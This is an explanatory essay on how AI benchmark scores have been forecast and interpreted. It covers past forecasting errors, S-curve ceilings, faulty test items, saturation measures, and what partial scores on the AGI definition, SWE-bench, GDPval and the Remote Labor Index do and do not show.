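Timing people gives a unit for measuring each task but does not, by itself, give one for measuring the model. A company whose jobs take a minute would hardly notice a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete, while one with two-hour jobs would gain a good deal. To work out what the doubling is worth, a company would have to weight these gains by its own mix of jobs, and the result would again be a fraction of tasks completed.

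## How past score curves and forecasts turned out

People who extend a benchmark curve predict the next score and usually also claim something about what that score will mean. That claim can be wrong even when the predicted score is right. For example, a forecaster may correctly predict that the best model will reach 80% by December without knowing whether the last ten points took more progress than the ten before them.

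### The case for extending the line

Forecasters can predict the next score without knowing how much capability a point represents, or whether every point represents the same amount. In the three-benchmark example, the slope of a score curve was the density of tasks near a model's level multiplied by the rate at which capability grew. If neither changes abruptly, next year's gain will be close to this year's.

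A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's post defended the rule of thumb that straight lines on graphs stay straight. The commenter thought the rule would work even if someone had applied a simple transformation to the vertical axis to straighten the past data, and asked her for a counterexample. A logarithmic axis is one such transformation, and METR's time horizons have followed a fairly straight line on it for years.

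Forecasters can backtest a forecasting method by hiding the later scores, predicting them from the earlier ones and measuring the error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses backtests to pick a method and applies it to three benchmarks for AI agents, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). A backtest shows how large a method's errors have been, even if people haven't settled what the scores measure.

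Even skilled forecasters find it hard to beat a simple trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. On the 38 questions with known answers, individuals did no better than an algorithm that continued the current trend, and there was no good evidence that the group medians did better. The algorithm did well partly on slow-moving quantities unrelated to AI, so the result supports extrapolating benchmark scores less than it seems to.

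### Forecasts since 2021

Jacob Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor whose group made MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters competed for prizes of $5,000 per question.

The table lists two of their forecasts alongside more recent ones from a survey of 421 people and from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. All are forecasts of the best score by a given date.

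| Forecast made | Benchmark | Target date | Central forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +38 |
| August 2021 | MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | +11 |
| Around the start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7 |
| Around the start of 2025 | Cybench | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| Around the start of 2025 | OSWorld (computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +13 |
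| Around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +1 |
| Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | End of 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | at least +19 |

Five of the seven forecasts were too low by more than ten points, and only one was too high.

The MATH forecast was the least accurate, and it also had the least history to extrapolate from. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and researchers had tried very few models. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) notes that the 50.3% result, from the model Minerva, came out on the day the question closed. A separate group of forecasters, whom Steinhardt had paid about $2,500, had given only about a 25% chance of a score that high by 2026.

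Forecasts improved after people had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance of a score that low or lower on MATH and a 66% chance on MMLU, so neither result surprised him. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than him. The professional forecasters from the original contest, however, again put far too little probability on the MMLU result.

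In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual results probabilities of 9% on MATH, 7% on MMLU and 20% on the reading test QuALITY. Experts in the field gave them 21%, 25% and 44%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The 2025 survey has the best record of the group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports how often the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Ideally this would happen four times in five. Across the survey's five benchmarks the share ranged from 70% to 87%, with an average of 81%. (The fifth benchmark was RE-Bench, whose scores compare models with human experts instead of counting completed tasks. The median forecast there was 1.1 and the result 1.13.)

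Part of this accuracy was luck. The combined median of 40% on the FrontierMath question was nearly perfect because it mixed two groups that had missed in opposite directions. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a set of predictions for 2026 made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction for time horizons on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but it turned out to be harder to judge.

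### When the test changes under the forecast

Experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench looks far too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out in a comment on that report that the problem set had just 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When the panel answered, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI models had already solved. The forecast was certainly wrong about the record score, but the evidence of a huge gain in ability is weak, because the 95% interval for a model that solves 5 of 15 problems runs from about 12% to 62%. The site also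 replaces its problems regularly, and the same model may score lower on the next set.

OSWorld also changed during the forecast period. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. The forecasters started from a best score of 24.5% on one version, and their forecasts were judged against a score of 72.6% on another.

On MATH, which score counted depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% result also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the contest did not allow. A few weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. Someone familiar with the contest's rules replied that results using calculators or scripts did not count, since a short program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible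 answers.

Gaining one skill can make a benchmark score jump. If a third of the problems are hard mainly because of the arithmetic, a model that becomes reliable at arithmetic may solve most of them at once, without having learned anything about geometry or proof.

### Two curves with the same beginning

Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. A common version is

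*S*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + ((*K* − 5)/5) × *g*^(−*t*))

where *K* is the ceiling, *t* counts the periods since a first score of 5%, and *g* sets the speed. The table shows one curve with a ceiling of 100% (*g* = 2.11) and one with a ceiling of 60% (*g* = 2.2).

| Reading | Ceiling of 100% | Gain | Ceiling of 60% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | 5% | |
| 2 | 10% | 5 | 10% | 5 |
| 3 | 19% | 9 | 18% | 8 |
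| 4 | 33% | 14 | 30% | 12 |
| 5 | 51% | 18 | 41% | 11 |
| 6 | 69% | 18 | 49% | 8 |
| 7 | 82% | 13 | 55% | 6 |

After three readings, the curve with a 100% ceiling and the curve with a 60% ceiling differ by one point. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, the standard error at that level is about 2.2 points, so nobody could tell which curve the models were on. A forecaster who assumed a 100% ceiling would predict 82% for the seventh reading, and one who assumed a 60% ceiling would predict 55%, a difference that comes entirely from the assumed ceiling. The curves are ten points apart by the fifth reading, but by then the 60% curve has completed more than half of its climb.

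Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its S-curve and would soon reach its ceiling, which they put at around 90%. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model and earlier checks had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks, so a model could have reached the forecast 88% only by passing a good number of the faulty ones.

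Faulty tasks can impose a low ceiling like this. If the tests for 40% of the tasks reject every answer, the models' success rate on the sound tasks is the score divided by 0.6, or 8, 17, 30, 50, 68, 82 and 92% at the seven readings. These models are ahead of those on the other curve at every reading, but the gains in their reported scores start to shrink two readings earlier.

### What flat curves are evidence of

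The 100% curve flattens too. Its next three scores would be 91, 95 and 98%, with gains of 9, 4 and 3 points. The gains shrink because fewer tasks are left to complete. The models still improve at the same pace, with the odds of success on a typical task growing by a factor of 2.11 per period. Since that factor is the same at the start of the curve, the rising gains there are not evidence of faster progress.

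If models improve steadily and task difficulty follows a bell curve, scores take as long to rise from 50% to 90% as from 10% to 50%. If the rise from 50% to 90% takes much longer, progress may have slowed, but a long tail of very hard tasks, or faulty tasks, would produce the same curve.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often score curves flatten at the top. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest level that seems reachable. If the scores are close together but not near that level, they call it stagnation. FrontierMath would count as stagnant before o3, when no model scored above about 2%.

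They measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks by comparing the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

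The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 20% would get the same index as five tied at 98%. A high index may therefore mean stagnation instead of saturation. The index also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Benchmark sizes ranged from a few tasks to hundreds of thousands, and Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of tasks with its square root to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark of 500 tasks on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%, the index is 0.90 with the square root and 0.10 with the actual number of tasks. When the researchers used the actual number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, but their order changed little, so the ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count of 29.

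When many properties were analyzed together, a benchmark's age and its number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of the number of tasks is partly built into the formula for the saturation index, because more tasks produce a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores.

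Keeping test questions private made no measurable difference, but the sample included only eight private benchmarks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Plateaus in benchmark scores are common, so finding a few of them is weak evidence that progress has slowed. If even the newer benchmarks are often flat at the top, a person who looks through a few dozen charts will always find several that seem to show a slowdown.

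### FrontierMath Tier 4

Models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath within 14 months of its launch. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. It was 48% in May 2026, and in September 2026 QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems.

| Date | Best score | Points gained per month since the last entry |
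|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | |
| May 2026 | 48% | 4.3 |
| September 2026, corrected set | 97.6% | 12.4 |

Scores on this chart rose nearly three times as fast after May as before, but Epoch AI corrected the test in June after finding errors in 38% of the original 50 problems. If models could solve none of the faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old test was 62%, and scores of 5% and 48% correspond to about 8% and 77% of the sound problems. On that assumption, scores rose 6.9 points a month up to May and 5.1 points a month afterward. This mild slowdown is no more meaningful than the apparent acceleration, because the score had almost reached 100%.

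The assumption is extreme, because models probably solved some of the faulty problems. Still, it shows how much a forecaster in May would have needed to know about the test. These are the predictions for September that follow from the first two scores:

| Method | Using the published scores | Assuming a ceiling of 62% on the old set |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 65% | 105% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 74% | 94% |

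The S-curve is close to the actual result only after the adjustment. A forecaster who relied on the unadjusted published scores would have predicted a score more than 20 points too low, and might have called Astra's result a break in the trend.

### A leap and a slowdown, followed up

In December 2024, within about a month of FrontierMath's release, o3 raised the best score on the benchmark to about 25%. The Epoch AI researcher who later reviewed the 2025 survey saw this as a leap. In May 2025 he wrote that he expected scores clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was not unreasonable, since about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level.

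The year ended at 40.7%. He concluded that he had made too much of o3's result, and that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument. The leap was also smaller than it had seemed, because the 25% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, while o3's best score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. Using Epoch AI's score, the leap was 17 points, and models gained another 22 points over the rest of the period.

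Epoch AI's 2026 audit casts some doubt on his retraction. It found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the only tiers that existed when the survey began. If no model could solve the flawed problems, a score of 40.7% meant solving 71% of the sound ones, close to the 75% he had considered possible. He may have overestimated the quality of the test rather than the ability of the models.

The claim of a slowdown came from SWE-bench Verified scores. Just after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the forum post *tdko's shortform* compared them with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research. The best score was 75%, but the scenario's trend required 85% by the end of that month. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, while one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of the year. tdko doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's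 horizon in 2025.

This held up as a prediction of scores. The best SWE-bench result at the end of the year was 80.9%, short of the August target, and no model came near eight times GPT-5's horizon. But the benchmark was a poor measure of the pace of progress. A score of 85% means passing 425 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI's audit left only 418 without a known fault. While the best score rose by six points over six months, the leading 50% time horizon rose from about 3 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 5 hours, is well above GPT-5's estimate.

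Other people who followed several measures also became more cautious that summer. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast, and that fully automating AI research before 2028 would now probably require a breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend. A later post on the same blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Its author calls these guesses unstable.

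### What a correct forecast leaves open

Benchmark scores can only rank systems by capability, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues. Even a forecaster who predicted every score correctly would therefore not know how fast capability had grown.

Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted faster gains on FrontierMath, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

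People can also agree on what the next score will be but disagree about what it shows. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expect advanced AI at very different dates. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to their different views on how closely benchmarks track the abilities that matter, so a correct forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores would not settle their dispute.

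The same respondents had well-calibrated intervals for benchmark scores but were worse at forecasting AI's commercial success. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained it.

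## Whether half the score means half the work

When a model completes 50% of a benchmark's tasks, that need not mean AI is halfway to doing the job the benchmark is about, in either time or work. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, took ten months to reach 48% and only four more to reach 97.6%. Being halfway to something outside the benchmark requires a defined end point, a zero that stands for having none of it, and weights that reflect which tasks matter.

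### What a halfway claim needs

How far along we are depends heavily on the end point we choose. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. We are therefore well past halfway if the goal is a robot that can do the work somewhere, but still near the start if it must also save an employer money. Anthropic calculates that reaching even 10% on this second measure would take 40 years if prices keep falling at their past rate.

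The score a model would get by guessing also matters. A model that scores 50% on a multiple-choice test with four options is only a third of the way from guessing (25%) to a perfect score.

Weights matter most when tasks differ greatly in size. Suppose a model completes 50 tasks that take a person 6 minutes each and fails 50 that take 8 hours each.

| What we count | Completed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
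| Tasks | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Hours of human work | 5 | 405 | 1.2% |

If the model could also complete one of the long tasks, its score would rise by one point, but its share of the hours would more than double, to 3.2%.

Weighting by hours still treats the tasks as separate, but in many jobs they depend on one another. If a job requires ten steps in a row, and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

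| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the ten-step job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 93.3% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a benchmark tests the steps one at a time, raising the score from 90% to 99% is worth more to this employer than raising it from 0% to 90%.

Real jobs often tolerate more failure. If the model can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes 90% of the jobs. Some work needs only one success in many attempts. For example, a mathematician with a program that checks proofs could let a model try ten times. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. A model that scores 50% can therefore be nearly useless or nearly as useful as one that always succeeds, depending on how people organise the work.

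### A percentage of AGI

People often want to know how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

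| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
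| Total | 27% | 57% | 43 |

The total score passed the halfway mark between GPT-4 in 2023 (27%) and GPT-5 in 2025 (57%). Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. Extending the trend in the totals assumes that progress will begin in these three domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't determine how much each ability should count. Within the domains, all scientific knowledge is worth 2 points, while moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately is worth 1. Generating images and videos is worth 3 points, and visual reasoning is worth 2.

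Applying other weights to the same domain scores changes the totals a good deal:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 10% each | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning at 20% each, the rest sharing 20% | 39% | 79% |
| The three memory domains at 20% each, the rest sharing 40% | 24% | 44% |
| Long-term memory storage at 50%, the rest sharing 50% | 15% | 32% |
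| Sixteen equal domains, with a score of zero on six physical or sensory ones | 17% | 36% |

The last row uses a count from *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which notes that the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory domains of human ability, such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. On that scale, a system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would score 50%.

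GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in every row because it scores at least as high in all ten domains. No choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead, but whether GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI depends on the weights. Its total could be anything from 0% (all the weight on memory storage) to 100% (all of it on mathematics).

Critics also object to adding up domain scores at all, because a high score in one domain can make up for a zero in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. It earns 9 points for its speed, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions using an ordinary average.

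Other averages also have problems. The geometric mean multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's would be 0%, because it scored zero on memory storage. If it scored 1% there instead, its geometric mean would be 39%, so a tiny improvement in one domain would appear to take AI more than a third of the way to AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues make several of these points themselves. They call their weights one of many possible choices and warn that the total could be misleading, since a system with 90% overall but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a good argument against adding up the scores.

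Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher end point than "well-educated adult" may suggest. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, so plenty of graduates would presumably fall short. They also don't offer the score as a forecast of automation, which would require comparing AI's output with work that somebody would use.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests, but in a real project, maintainers read a change to the code and decide whether to merge it, meaning to add it to the project's main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

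Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

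Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automated grader did (standard error 2.7 points). Some of the rejected changes had poor style or broke other code, and some failed to fix the original problem. If half of all passing changes are good enough to merge, a model that scores 50% on the benchmark has produced mergeable changes for about a quarter of the issues.

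Code that the maintainers rejected may still have saved someone work. A developer might fix bad style in a few minutes. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get to revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on the models' capability.

The study gives much weaker evidence about trends. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of passing code that maintainers would accept may have changed since.

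### A sample of office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best case for using a varied collection of tasks to measure real work. To choose its tasks, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

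Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. They matched the tasks to a US government database of the work each occupation involves, and other experts reviewed the tasks. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's. The files were unlabelled, although a model's style sometimes gave it away. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in the original study was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI had an interest in the results, but the winner came from a competitor. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins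 and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

If there are no ties, a 50% win rate means that an expert who looks at a random task from the set is as likely to prefer the model's work as the professional's. This is parity with professionals on these tasks, not halfway to it. The score doesn't show whether the model can do all the tasks or only half of them, because a model could reach 50% by matching the professional closely every time, or by doing much better on half the tasks and failing the rest.

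Work can also lose a comparison without being a failure. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work.

The win rate still counts every task equally. The public tasks range in estimated value from $13 to $4,114, and each occupation contributes the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and worse on longer ones. Weighting tasks by hours would therefore probably lower the models' win rate, though the difference should be much smaller than in the example of the 6-minute and 8-hour tasks.

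Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional might save by trying the model first, checking its work, and doing the task from scratch if the model's version isn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is the win rate, and *H* is the time a person needs without the model. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. The models took only minutes. The 50% and 100% rows below use GPT-5's working time of about 4.5 minutes.

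| Win rate | Expected time | Compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 15% longer |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 11% shorter |
| 50% | 316 minutes | 22% shorter |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 72% shorter |

A model that wins half the time saves less than a quarter of the hours, and one that wins less than about 28% of the time makes the professional slower. In practice, people may save more time, because they get quicker at reviewing and can often repair a draft instead of starting again. But the calculation leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake.

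The same effect could help explain why open-source developers in a 2025 METR trial worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised many experts. Although the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own, developers can lose more time than they save if they spend long enough checking and correcting code that passes tests but isn't ready to merge. The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show whether current models slow developers down.

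GDPval leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge. It also gives the model a full description of what to do, which people at work often have to find out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with very high scores would change these jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

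### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and audio editing. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which a majority of evaluators judge that the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

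In February 2026, the best scores on this benchmark and two others that test valuable digital work were far apart. Brand and Burnham give these figures:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly projects with visual output | 29 hours | 4% |

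Depending on which of these scores they cited, someone could have claimed in the same month that AI was three quarters, less than a third or a twenty-fifth of the way to automating digital work. The benchmarks differ in the kind of work they test, the standard for success and the harness, and none of them covers digital work as a whole.

The Remote Labor Index also records what each project cost, so readers can compare the share of projects an agent completed with the share of the total value. The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the possible $143,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. With so few successes, one expensive project could change these figures a great deal.

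The benchmark also has an Elo rating, which has no true zero, so the ratio between two ratings is meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues set the human baseline at 1,000, and Manus got 509. Only the 491-point difference is meaningful, and it corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1 against Manus. If they had set the baseline at 2,000, Manus would have got 1,509 and seemed three quarters of the way to human level instead of half.

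Scores have risen quickly since. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous record was 4.17%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only the 218 projects that evaluators had judged by then.

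Part of the increase may come from the harness. Models now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent reviews their work and sends it back for improvement. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These conditions are reasonable for finding out what AI can do, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

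The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the human evaluators gave it 6.25%. The judge's scores would have been good enough to rank the models but badly wrong as a measure of how much work they could do.

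On these projects, models were no less likely to succeed when the work had taken a person longer, whereas on GDPval and METR's software tasks, success falls as tasks get longer. Current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Human hours are therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects will be hardest for AI, though weighting tasks by them is useful for estimating how much labour AI could replace.

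Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not show that an AI can do all remote work. The benchmark excludes projects that require a team, projects that require talking with the client (such as tutoring), and work that evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser (such as back-end programming).

### Better than what share of people?

In the debate over grab-bag scores, one commenter proposed reporting the percentage of people a model outperforms at a task we care about. We already use exam results this way to choose between human candidates, and they work at least passably well.

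A percentile is less affected by the choice of tasks than the fraction solved is. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the test's makers add 100 more that the model and every person tested can solve. The model's score rises from 50% to 75%, but its percentile stays the same because the added tasks don't change how it ranks against people.

A percentile is a rank, so it doesn't show whether a model is halfway to anything. A model at the 50th percentile did better than half of the people who took the test, but those people may all have similar abilities. If their abilities follow a bell curve, moving from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes more than four times as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th. A percentile also depends on who took the test. A model that does better than 90% of the public on calculus problems may do worse than every professional mathematician.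 Once a model outperforms everyone who took the test, its percentile can't rise, however much the model improves.

Employers can learn a lot from a candidate's exam results because people who do well on the exam usually have other abilities that the job requires. An AI model with high scores may lack those abilities. In the AGI assessment, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. A law firm that hires a graduate with an excellent exam result can safely assume that she will remember last week's meeting with a client, but it would have to test an AI model's memory separately.
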